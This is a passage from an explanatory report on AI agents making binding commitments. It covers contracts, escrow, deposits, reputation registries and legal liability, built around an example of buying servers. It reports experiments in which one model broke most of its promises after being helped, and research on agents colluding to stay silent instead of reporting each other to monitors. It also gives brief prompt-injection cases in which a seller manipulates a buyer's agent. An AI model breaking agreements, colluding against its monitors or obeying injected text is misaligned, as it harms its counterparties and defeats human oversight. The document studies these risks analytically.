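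- A *natural-language contract* consists of the negotiation itself. Before each move, a separate model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A *points contract* commits a player who reaches the goal to give the other up to 20 points, which gives the other a reason to help.

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

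Vague wording and poor enforcement contributed less to this fall than the agents' tendency to act as if an incomplete contract had settled everything. The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the programmatic ones, roughly 2.6 per game, and the model that enforced them made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so either kind of contract usually left something to arrange during the game. With natural-language contracts, the agents proposed 1.4 further exchanges per game, compared with 3.0 under programmatic contracts. When they declined to make one, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under programmatic contracts.

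The server purchase could fail in the same way. Suppose the two agents agree in conversation on a price and a delivery date but forget the power cables. If the company's agent considers the deal complete, the servers may arrive on time but be unusable. A list of agreed items makes the omission easier to notice, but doesn't ensure that anyone will check for it.

In a further 320 games on mutually dependent boards, Wyse and colleagues paired different models. The table gives the results when GPT-4.1 moved second.

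| Pair | Player | Promises kept without a contract | Average points without a contract | Average points with a programmatic contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 34 of 43 | 3.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 102 | 51.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 38 of 54 | 70.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 63.0 | 60.8 |

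Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. Both did better with a contract. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with one, so a contract is not worth having in every deal. A contract is most useful when a partner may be unreliable, and the company cannot know whether the unknown seller is reliable.

Contracts helped players less if they already had an advantage. On asymmetric boards, the average score of Blue, the disadvantaged player, rose by 68% with a programmatic contract, while Red's did not change significantly. A party that can manage alone may see little reason to sign unless the other pays for its help. When GPT-4.1 negotiated such payments in points contracts, Red obtained a net 12.9 points if the players could see each other's position and chips, but 5.1 if they couldn't. The company has a similar reason to hide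 any urgent need for servers.

The evidence has limits. Most games matched a model with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, but the other models played only once per board and contract type. All six models are well behind today's best. Each game had only two players, who never met again, and each prompt included the best route for both of them, which real negotiators would have to work out for themselves.

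### Threats and extortion

An agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually also bind itself to a threat. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

Even a promise to behave well can help a criminal. Suppose a ransomware attacker encrypts data worth $50,000 to a company and demands money to restore it. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the attacker will keep its word, paying makes sense only up to $10,000. But if a program is certain to release the data on payment, the attacker can demand almost $50,000.

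Commitments also affect ordinary bargaining. In the server purchase, any price between $8,000 and $11,000 would benefit both sides. If the company's agent irrevocably binds itself to pay no more than $8,500, the seller has to accept or lose the sale. But if the seller's agent has just bound itself to take no less than $10,500, there is no deal, and both sides miss out on the gains. Each agent has an incentive to commit before the other does, which Hammond and colleagues call a commitment race.

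A commitment that nobody can stop can be dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack disabled its leaders. It was meant to deter an attack, but a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Allowing people to intervene doesn't always prevent harm. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

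Some commitments protect against threats. A company that could bind itself never to pay a ransom would give attackers less reason to target it. But if someone attacked anyway, the company could not change its mind and pay, so it would lose its data.

### Agreements that harm other people

Agents can also use binding agreements against people outside them. In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, for example, "cooperation" means that two competing sellers both charge $5 instead of undercutting each other down to $2. Contracts gave the sellers 71% of the gain from cooperating. The game leaves out their customers, who would pay more than twice as much. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk and advise caution in applying their results.

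Secret cooperation at other people's expense is called *collusion*, and pricing software may already collude without any contract. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt such software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. If the agents of all the sellers on the company's list could also sign a contract that penalised any quote below $9,500, no seller would gain by offering a lower price.

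Collusion can also defeat safety measures in which one AI agent checks another. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent is tempted to report the other, and cooperating means staying silent. In their experiments, agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other's programs. The openness that could help a buyer and a seller trust each other would therefore be harmful between an agent and its monitor. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of such systems should control what the agents can learn about one another.

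### Limiting what agents can commit to

Hammond and colleagues propose deciding in which areas agents may make commitments and which kinds of commitments to permit. In the most dangerous areas, such as the control of nuclear weapons, humans should remain involved. They also recommend research on commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

Both proposals involve a trade-off, because a promise that someone can cancel is less reliable. If an employee of the company could withdraw the payment at any time, the seller would be no safer than before. One solution is to fix the conditions for cancellation in advance. For example, the contract could let the company withdraw the payment only until the seller ships.

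Hammond and colleagues also favour institutions that build trust without irrevocable commitments, such as lasting identifiers for agents and reputation systems based on them. These are harder to use for extortion, because an agent must first become known for carrying out threats that also harm itself, and then escape punishment for it. But reputation was the least effective mechanism in CoopEval, so this safer approach may support fewer deals.

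A purchasing agent needs only a narrow power to make binding promises. The company could let it commit up to $9,500 to one seller until Friday, payable on delivery, and block all other commitments. That would be enough to reassure the seller, but the agent could not use it to threaten anyone or fix prices.

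## Escrow, deposits and programs that carry out a promise

The company can bind itself to pay by giving up control of the money before the seller ships. In *escrow*, a third party or a program holds the money and releases it only under agreed conditions. The program is usually a *smart contract*, which runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It transfers the money by fixed rules that neither the company nor the seller can change alone.

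### Fixing a value is different from promising to act

Cryptographers use "commitment" more narrowly, to mean a way to fix a value without revealing it. Suppose the company asks three sellers for sealed bids. Each seller chooses a long random number *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *bid*). Once all three have published, they reveal their bids and random numbers, and anyone can check these against the hashes. A seller can't change its bid after seeing the others, because it would need a different bid with the same hash. The random number keeps the bid secret until the seller reveals it. Without it, a rival could hash every price up to $20,000 and see which one matches.

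Such a *cryptographic commitment* proves what a seller bid, but it doesn't make the seller deliver at that price. A seller that regrets its bid can even refuse to reveal it. To make the bids binding, the company could require each seller to leave a deposit, which the seller loses if it fails to reveal or honour its bid.

### The server purchase in escrow

Changing who performs first only moves the risk to the other side. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, showed this with x402, a protocol that lets a web service charge a program for each request. By default, the service does the work before it is paid, and it went unpaid in both test cases designed to cause this. Requiring payment up front prevented that, but in both cases where the service failed, the buyer had paid for nothing.

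With escrow, neither side holds the money while the other performs. ERC-8183, a February 2026 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines a simple escrow contract. The server purchase would go through it as follows.

1. The two agents agree on a price, a deadline and an *evaluator*, who will decide whether the delivery is acceptable.
2. The company deposits $9,500 in the contract, normally in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The seller can see the deposit on the blockchain.
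3. The seller ships the servers and submits evidence, such as a receipt signed by the carrier.
4. The evaluator compares the evidence with the order and tells the contract to accept or reject the delivery.
5. The contract pays the seller or refunds the company. If it receives no decision before it expires, the company gets its money back.

The refund after expiry protects the company from a seller who never ships, but it is risky for a seller who does ship, because the company can end up with both the servers and the money if the evaluator goes offline. The parties could write a contract with different defaults, as in this invented example.

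| What happens | What the contract does with the $9,500 |
|---|---|
| The carrier doesn't confirm delivery by Friday | Refunds the company |
| The carrier confirms delivery and the company doesn't object within three days | Pays the seller |
| The company objects within three days | Holds the money until an arbitrator decides |
| The arbitrator doesn't decide within 14 days | Passes the case to a second arbitrator named in the contract |

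Sun and colleagues tested how much the evaluator's role matters. They ran the ERC-8183 contract unchanged on a local blockchain, using documents that a program could check for correctness by hashing. Three versions of the evaluator gave very different results for deliveries made before the deadline.

| Evaluator | Bad deliveries paid | Good deliveries paid |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen party decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
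| A program checks the document, but only the chosen party can start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the seller can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers chose the test conditions, so the counts show what each version permits rather than how often evaluators fail in practice. Still, an automatic check protected honest sellers only when they could start it themselves. None of the 12 agent systems and standards that Sun and colleagues reviewed fully guaranteed that bad work would go unpaid.

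No program can inspect a server by hashing it, so this purchase still needs an evaluator, either a person or an agent, to judge evidence from the carrier or the company. The evaluator is then the obvious target for a cheat. A second survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), describes four ways to attack an evaluator. A seller could bribe one, secretly operate one, or flood the pool of candidates with evaluators it controls. An attacker could also insert a malicious evaluator by getting a transaction onto the blockchain just before the real assignment. ERC-8183 lets the buyer choose the evaluator, so the seller should check who it is before shipping.

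### How large a deposit has to be

Escrow guarantees that the company has the money, but the seller may still deliver something worse than it promised. Suppose the seller could save $3,000 by fitting used parts, and there is a 40% chance that anyone notices. A deposit from the seller, held in the same contract, can make this unprofitable.

Let *g* be the gain from the breach, *p* the probability of detection and *D* the deposit. If the seller keeps the gain even when someone catches it, the breach is worth *g* − *pD* on average. It doesn't pay when

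*D* > *g*/*p*.

With *g* = $3,000 and *p* = 0.4, the deposit has to exceed $7,500. If the seller also lost its gain when caught, the breach would be worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pD*, and any deposit above $4,500 would be enough. If the company doubled the chance of detection to 80% through better inspection, any deposit above $3,750 would deter the seller even if it kept the gain.

These formulas assume that an honest seller never loses its deposit. Let *f* be the probability that it does, for example because the company damages a server and blames the seller. An honest seller then loses *fD* on average, so the deposit has to exceed *g*/(*p* − *f*). If *f* is 10%, the threshold rises from $7,500 to $10,000. With a $10,000 deposit, an honest seller would expect to lose $1,000 per order to false accusations, two thirds of the $1,500 it earns on the servers. If honest and dishonest sellers were equally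 likely to lose their deposits, no deposit would deter cheating.

If the company receives the forfeited deposit, it has a reason to invent complaints. The contract could instead destroy the money or give it to a charity, but then a company that really did get used parts would receive no compensation. A compromise is to pay the company only its proven loss.

A seller who never loses a deposit still can't use the money while it is held. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $7,500 for 30 days costs about $62. That is bearable for one order, but a seller with 200 such orders open would need $1.5 million for deposits. Large deposits can therefore exclude small or new sellers who would have been honest.

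### Cheats who return under new names

An agent has reason to protect its reputation only if losing it would leave the agent worse off. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal from its customers, abandon its name and start again under another. In the model, a good reputation brings future business that the agent would lose by cheating, but it also persuades customers to entrust the agent with more money, which makes cheating more profitable.

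A deposit that grows with the amount entrusted can offset this. Suppose customers entrust an agent with $100,000 per month, and it earns a 5% fee but could steal half the money. If it considers only the current month, it compares $5,000 in fees with $50,000 from theft. The deposit has to be slightly larger than the $45,000 difference, because an honest agent also bears the cost of tying it up. If that cost is 2% of the deposit per month, the minimum deposit is $45,000/0.98, or about $45,900. This would cost the honest agent about $918 a month, or 18% of its fees.

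If returning under a new name cost $5,000, the required deposit would fall to about $40,800. The calculation leaves out future income, and an agent that valued it would need an even smaller deposit. Gatta and colleagues also suggest that a marketplace could pay interest on deposits to reduce the burden on honest agents. But the model assumes a cheat always loses its deposit. If customers detect only some thefts, the deposit has to be larger, as in the server purchase.

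Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents without money use their reputation as collateral. The model of Gatta and colleagues shows why this collateral is weak. An agent that can easily replace its name loses little by forfeiting the old one, but it can't recover a forfeited cash deposit by changing its name.

### Accounts with spending rules

Anyone who has the private key to an ordinary blockchain account can spend everything in it. Under the Ethereum standard ERC-4337, the account is itself a program that can check each payment against rules. Another Ethereum standard, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account adopt such a program temporarily. The company could give its agent an account that pays only into approved escrow contracts, up to $10,000 in total, until Friday. These rules would bind even someone who stole the agent's key, unlike the limit in the company's own payment program.

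The seller can read the rules on the blockchain and confirm that the agent has authority to pay. If the rules include the $10,000 limit, however, the seller also learns how much it can ask for. The company could avoid this by waiting until the agents have agreed on the price before funding the account with $9,500 and adding the rules.

Few developers use such accounts for agents. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found either standard mentioned in only two of 560 relevant code repositories. Most agents evidently pay with an unrestricted key or from their operator's own account.

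### Registries for agents

ERC-8004, which reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, is meant to help agents assess strangers. It defines three public registries.

- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The *Reputation Registry* lets customers publish ratings.
- The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a TEE attestation or a cryptographic proof.

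Anyone can register an agent. Registrations are also transferable, so a cheat could buy an old name along with its good ratings. The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can create a second account and rate from there. It also doesn't require a rating to refer to a real purchase.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It flagged reviewers whose behaviour suggested that one party was operating many accounts.

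| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

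The ratings are also easy to distort because they have no fixed scale and the registry summarizes them with a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three main networks, so the strongest of the intended checks was unavailable.

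*AgentValve* (2026) concludes from such findings that a buyer that authorizes payments directly from a public score can lose any amount, because the registry doesn't limit how much it risks. It proposes a network in which agents limit how much they will risk with others they know. A cheat can create thousands of fake agents that vouch for one another, but this doesn't raise the total that honest agents have agreed to risk.

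### How much real trade there is

Shen and colleagues report 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, but this is a poor measure of how many agents are at work. On some blockchains, huge numbers of accounts registered one agent each, which looks like an attempt to collect free tokens. On others, a few accounts registered dozens of agents each. The 505,567 ratings came from only 21,872 accounts, and a single account wrote all the ratings on one blockchain.

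Payments are a better indication of trade. Shen and colleagues counted 432,913 payments, worth only $130,171 in total, through a widely used x402 contract on Base. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. The number of payments per month fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August.

Much of the money was probably not trade. On 4 December 2025, 2,544 payments totaled $103,687. Someone started with $9,997 and sent about half of it on, and the recipients kept splitting and forwarding what they received. At least 42% of that day's total was the same dollars counted again. All other payments, over ten months, came to about $26,500, less than three server purchases like the company's. These figures are a lower bound, since x402 payments can bypass this contract or use other blockchains. But they are not evidence that agents yet trade this way on a significant scale.

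### Selling an idea without giving it away

Escrow works for servers because the seller can prove that it has them without handing them over. An idea is harder to sell because a buyer won't pay for it without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the 1960s. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are the usual remedy, but proving in court that someone used an idea in breach of one is difficult.

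Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose that two AI agents inspect and negotiate over the idea inside a TEE.

1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

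Suppose an idea is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, but only $400,000 to the seller alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and keeps its $400,000, and the buyer gets nothing. In the TEE, the two agents can gain an extra $600,000, which the model assumes they split equally, so the buyer pays $700,000 and each side gains $300,000. In general, if the seller alone could realise a share α of the idea's value, the price is (1 + α)/2 of that value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that with secure hardware and faultless agents, the seller reveals the whole idea and both sides are better off than without the TEE.

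A zero-knowledge proof would not work as well, because the buyer has to know what to ask the seller to prove. In the paper's example, a seller proves that something can lift 10,000 pounds, and the buyer, who expected a forklift, receives an elephant. Merely proving that a problem has a solution can also help a competitor find it.

### When the hardware or the agents are imperfect

The operator of a TEE may be able to break into it and steal the idea. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several providers so that no single one can read it. In their example, any three of five providers can reconstruct it together. Each provider has a 0.5% chance of getting caught if it acts alone, and the authors assume that a conspiracy is easier to notice, which brings the chance for three to 4.4%. If the three share an idea worth *ω* equally and each loses *C* when caught, cheating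 doesn't pay as long as

(1 − 0.044) × *ω*/3 ≤ 0.044 × *C*.

The idea is then safe if it is worth no more than about 0.138*C*. Stephenson and colleagues estimate *C* at $7.5 billion from the future profits of the whole TEE industry, which gives a limit of roughly $1 billion. If the idea is worth more, the seller would reveal only the part the system can protect.

This condition is the deposit formula for the case where a cheat who gets caught loses its gain. If the providers could keep the gain, the limit would fall only slightly, to about $990 million. The other assumptions affect the limit far more. An outside hacker or a dishonest data centre employee has no $7.5 billion business to lose. If all five providers use the same manufacturer's chips, one flaw might expose every share of the secret. The providers would also be protecting many ideas at once, and the penalty has to outweigh everything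 they could steal in one attempt. The $1 billion limit is therefore much too optimistic for hardware with the known weaknesses of today's TEEs.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. In one version of the model, where the seller receives 60% of an idea's value, a buyer without a budget starts to lose money on average when its agent's errors can reach 40% of the highest possible value of an idea. Setting a budget raises this threshold to 60%. These errors are random, but a dishonest seller could put a prompt injection in the description of its idea and make the buyer's agent spend the full budget every time.

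### Promising to forget

The last step of such a deal depends on the buyer's agent forgetting what it saw. Unlike people, software can delete its memory on demand, and a TEE can give others evidence that it will. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines what becomes possible when a player can commit to forgetting. In its solution to Arrow's problem, the buyer pays into escrow before inspecting the information, then either keeps the information or forgets it and gets the money back.

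Forgetting can even benefit the one who forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, the same customer visits a shop on two days. The product is worth the same amount to the customer both times, anywhere from $0 to $1, but the shop doesn't know the amount.

If the shop remembers the first day, it does best to charge 30 cents that day, then 60 cents if the customer bought and 30 cents if not. A customer who expects this buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 60 cents to them, because buying reveals that they would pay more. The shop earns an average of 45 cents per customer over the two days. If it reliably forgets the customer overnight, it charges 50 cents each day. Half the customers then buy on both days, and the average rises to 50 cents. A hardware seller whose agent forgets past orders could gain in the same way, because customers would have less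 reason to hide how much they need its servers.

Forgetting can also serve as a threat. In another example by Schlegel and Sun, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Normally each would wait for the other to give in. If the buyer visibly forgets how long the negotiation has lasted, the seller can no longer wear the buyer down by waiting, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives in.

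The promise to forget is only credible if the TEE holds the sole copy and deletes everything. If an agent rejects an idea by saying "we already use a similar cooling method", its owner learns something about the idea, so the program should release only a fixed answer, such as "no deal". A broken promise to forget is harder to detect than a missing payment, because the buyer can use the idea years later and claim to have thought of it independently.

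### The case for and against a program nobody can stop

Xu argues that because agents can't sue one another, they need contracts that execute automatically. A smart contract serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. Its inflexibility is an advantage when one side would otherwise exploit the other. For example, once a seller has built servers that only one company wants, that company can't threaten to withhold payment to get a lower price.

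The same inflexibility makes errors permanent. Algithami notes that blockchain transactions can't be undone, and that flaws in smart contracts have led to irreversible losses of billions of dollars. Even a flawless contract can carry out a mistaken order. If the agent orders servers that don't fit the company's racks, the contract will pay for them as soon as they arrive. Unforeseen events can also lead to unfair results. If a storm delays the delivery from Friday to Saturday, a contract with a Friday deadline refunds the company, even though the seller has spent $8,000 and the servers are on the truck.

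Irrevocable execution best suits small purchases of things a program can check, such as a computation with a proof, because the possible loss is small and little is open to interpretation. Purchases of physical goods worth thousands of dollars need some way to correct mistakes. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, similarly argues for limited autonomy with ways to involve a person and obtain redress, and rejects the idea that all finance should run on blockchains.

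### What cancellation and arbitration cost

A *cancellation window* lets a party withdraw for a fixed period. If the company can cancel within 24 hours of its deposit, an employee has time to notice that the agent ordered the wrong servers. The seller should wait to ship until the window closes, so the main drawback is a day's delay. If the window stayed open until delivery, the seller would again have to spend $8,000 without knowing whether it would get paid.

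A company that made no mistake could also benefit from a free right to cancel. Its agent could reserve the servers at $9,500, keep looking for a better price, and cancel if it found one. Meanwhile, the seller might turn away other customers. A cancellation fee, such as $100, would discourage this and still cost far less than buying the wrong servers.

Arbitration can deal with events the contract doesn't cover, such as the storm. But it takes time, and an arbitrator may be wrong or corrupt. Some blockchain services use juries instead. Sun and colleagues describe how one of them, Kleros, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have deposited, so nobody gains influence by splitting their deposit among many names. Someone with enough money can still buy influence, however.

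Even with an honest arbitrator, the cost of a dispute gives the company new leverage. Suppose a dispute would cost the seller $600 in fees and staff time that it can't recover. The company could threaten to object to a perfect delivery unless the seller grants a $500 discount, and the seller would lose less by agreeing. This is the same hold-up problem as before, but over $500 instead of $9,500.

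Requiring a deposit from the party that objects can discourage baseless objections. If the arbitrator wrongly sides with the company 10% of the time, a baseless objection gains the company $950 on average. To outweigh that gain, the company should forfeit at least $1,056 in the 90% of cases it loses. A much larger deposit would also deter honest objections, since the company might lose a justified case.

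A backup decision helps only if it reaches the contract before the contract's own deadline, as Sun and colleagues point out. If the contract refunds the company on day 14 and an arbitrator needs up to ten days, the seller has to appeal by day 4. It is safer for the contract to pause its deadline when someone objects.

The contract should also limit the damage a bad arbitrator can do, by letting the arbitrator divide the $9,500 only between the company and the seller. A bribed arbitrator could still favour the wrong side, but could not take the money directly from the contract.

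## Who is bound in law when an agent agrees

A smart contract can pay out only the money it holds. If the agent orders servers for $15,000 when the company has deposited $9,500, or if the parties use no escrow, contract law determines who owes the unpaid amount. The AI agent can't owe it, because legal systems generally let only people and organisations own money, make contracts and appear in court. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes the same position in US law. An agent's agreement therefore binds either a person or company behind it or nobody.

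### Whose agreement it is

Machines ordered goods from each other long before language models existed. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) to remove doubts about such orders. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review, and this definition is broad enough to include an AI agent.

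Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a contract can arise "by the interaction of electronic agents of the parties", even if no person knew what the agents were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". UETA's official comments explain that this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, because the agent is that person's tool. A company therefore can't escape its agent's order by showing that no employee intended it, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

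The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret how the definition applies to such programs.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) expressly covers such systems. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing the system's actions. If they have agreed on none, an action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected.

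If the company rents its agent from a vendor, the order could in principle belong to either. Under the guide, it belongs to the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. In the server purchase, that is normally the company. The company may still have a claim against the vendor for supplying a faulty agent, but the seller doesn't have to wait for that claim to be resolved.

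### Authority and mistake

Attribution establishes whose order it was, but that party may have grounds not to honour it. With human employees, the usual argument is that the employee exceeded their authority. *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the employee to do. *Apparent authority* arises when the principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the employee has permission. If a company appoints a purchasing manager and pays for the manager's orders for years, it usually can't reject the next one because of a limit it kept secret.

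How far these rules apply to software is unsettled. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. On that view, the company is responsible for an order its program places, much as it would be for a letter from its own printer, whatever limits it had set on the program. A court that applied agency law by analogy might let the company argue that the program had no authority to place the order. UNCITRAL leaves each country's agency law in place, so the answer may depend on where the dispute is heard.

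A party can also argue that it made a mistake. In the US, one side's mistake can be enough to cancel a contract if the mistake was serious, that side did not bear the risk of it, and the other side had reason to know about it. A court may also cancel a contract that would be unconscionable to enforce. English law is generally stricter, and focuses on cases where the other side knew of a mistake about the terms.

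Under UETA, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, such as typing 40 instead of 4, can cancel if the machine offered no chance to correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A company whose own agent makes the mistake has no such right. It can protect itself by agreeing with the seller on a procedure that detects errors in transmission, such as a confirmation that repeats the quantity and total. If the company then follows the procedure and the seller does not, the company can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have revealed.

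Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, goes further. It stops the seller from relying on an automated action if

- the company could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The first condition may become harder to meet. Agents are now known to misread prices and follow injected instructions, so a court could decide that a company using one should have expected this kind of error.

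### Four versions of the server purchase

The table applies these rules to four invented orders. The results are likely ones, since courts have yet to settle several of the points.

| What the agent does | Does the order bind the company? |
|---|---|
| It orders four servers for $9,500 | Yes |
| It orders servers for $15,000 and presents a signed mandate that shows the $10,000 limit | Probably not |
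| It orders servers for $15,000, and only the company's payment program contains the limit | Probably |
| It orders 40 servers for $95,000 after a prompt injection | It depends on who planted the text and what the seller should have noticed |

The first order binds the company even if it finds a better offer the next morning.

With the second, the seller has evidence that the agent lacked authority, so it can hardly claim to have believed otherwise. The company would weaken its case if it knowingly kept the servers, because accepting the benefit of an unauthorised order usually counts as approving it, which lawyers call *ratification*.

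In the third order, the payment program's spending limit would block the $15,000 payment, but the company would probably still owe the money. If the seller could resell the servers for only $13,000, it could generally claim the $2,000 difference. The company can avoid this liability by also keeping the agent's signing key in a program that signs only orders within the limit. It could instead announce that any order above $12,000 needs an employee's signature. This would keep the real limit private, but the company would risk an unwanted order for up to $12,000.

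A seller who plants a prompt injection can't enforce the resulting order, because it obtained the order by fraud. The case is harder when a stranger hides the injection in a customer review, because neither the buyer nor the seller is to blame. UNCITRAL's guide says that article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the buying company must still show that the seller should have noticed something was wrong. An order for 40 servers after a request for a quote on four would be suspicious, but a $9,500 order that the injection diverted from a cheaper competitor would look normal, and the company would probably have to pay.

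Under UETA, a company can dispute an order by proving that it was forged, for example by a thief with a stolen key. An injected order is harder to classify, because the company's own program produced it and signed it with the company's key. A court could treat it as a forgery or as a malfunction of the company's tool. If the injection instead redirects a payment to a stranger, the company normally still owes the seller, since paying the wrong person does not settle a debt.

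### What courts and regulators have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger bought a ticket after the airline's chatbot wrongly indicated that a bereavement discount would still be available after the purchase. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. The case concerned a misleading statement, so it doesn't settle when an automated order creates a contract.

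In *Quoine v. B2C2*, Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 on contracts made by automated programs. When Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange ran short of market data, B2C2's trading program used a preset price and sold ether for about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court held that the trades were valid and Quoine had no right to reverse them. Because the programs were deterministic, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that the programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake by other traders.

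This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the particular price it offers. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a user's knowledge and intention in such cases, but left the matter to judges.

In August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had obtained to bar Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from acting for customers on Amazon's website. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. It reasoned that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable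 on other grounds, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for customers. The law professor Eric Goldman adds that a provider which does more to help its users could itself become legally responsible, though nobody knows how much more help that would take.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance issued by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in March 2026, states that a business is responsible if an agent it uses with consumers breaks the law. This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), and it concerns agents that serve a business's customers, not agents that buy from other businesses. The server purchase therefore still depends on ordinary contract law.

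### Purchases that were authorised but badly judged

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. The user authorised the agent to pay, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

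US payment rules offer little help with this. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, protects consumers against payments made by someone without actual authority. If the consumer gave that person the card or password, the payment generally counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to use it. For credit cards, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that did not arrive as agreed. Neither rule clearly fits the holiday, because if the agent is merely a tool, the user made the payments.

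Wagman concludes that existing dispute procedures may provide a remedy but don't clearly establish who should bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates are meant to provide this missing evidence.

Some banks are trying to avoid the risk. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks detect and remove agents they have not approved. In November 2026 Wells Fargo updated its online terms to make customers responsible for their agents, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether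 major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. A bank's terms can't remove consumers' rights under Regulation E, but those rights matter only if the payment counts as unauthorised.

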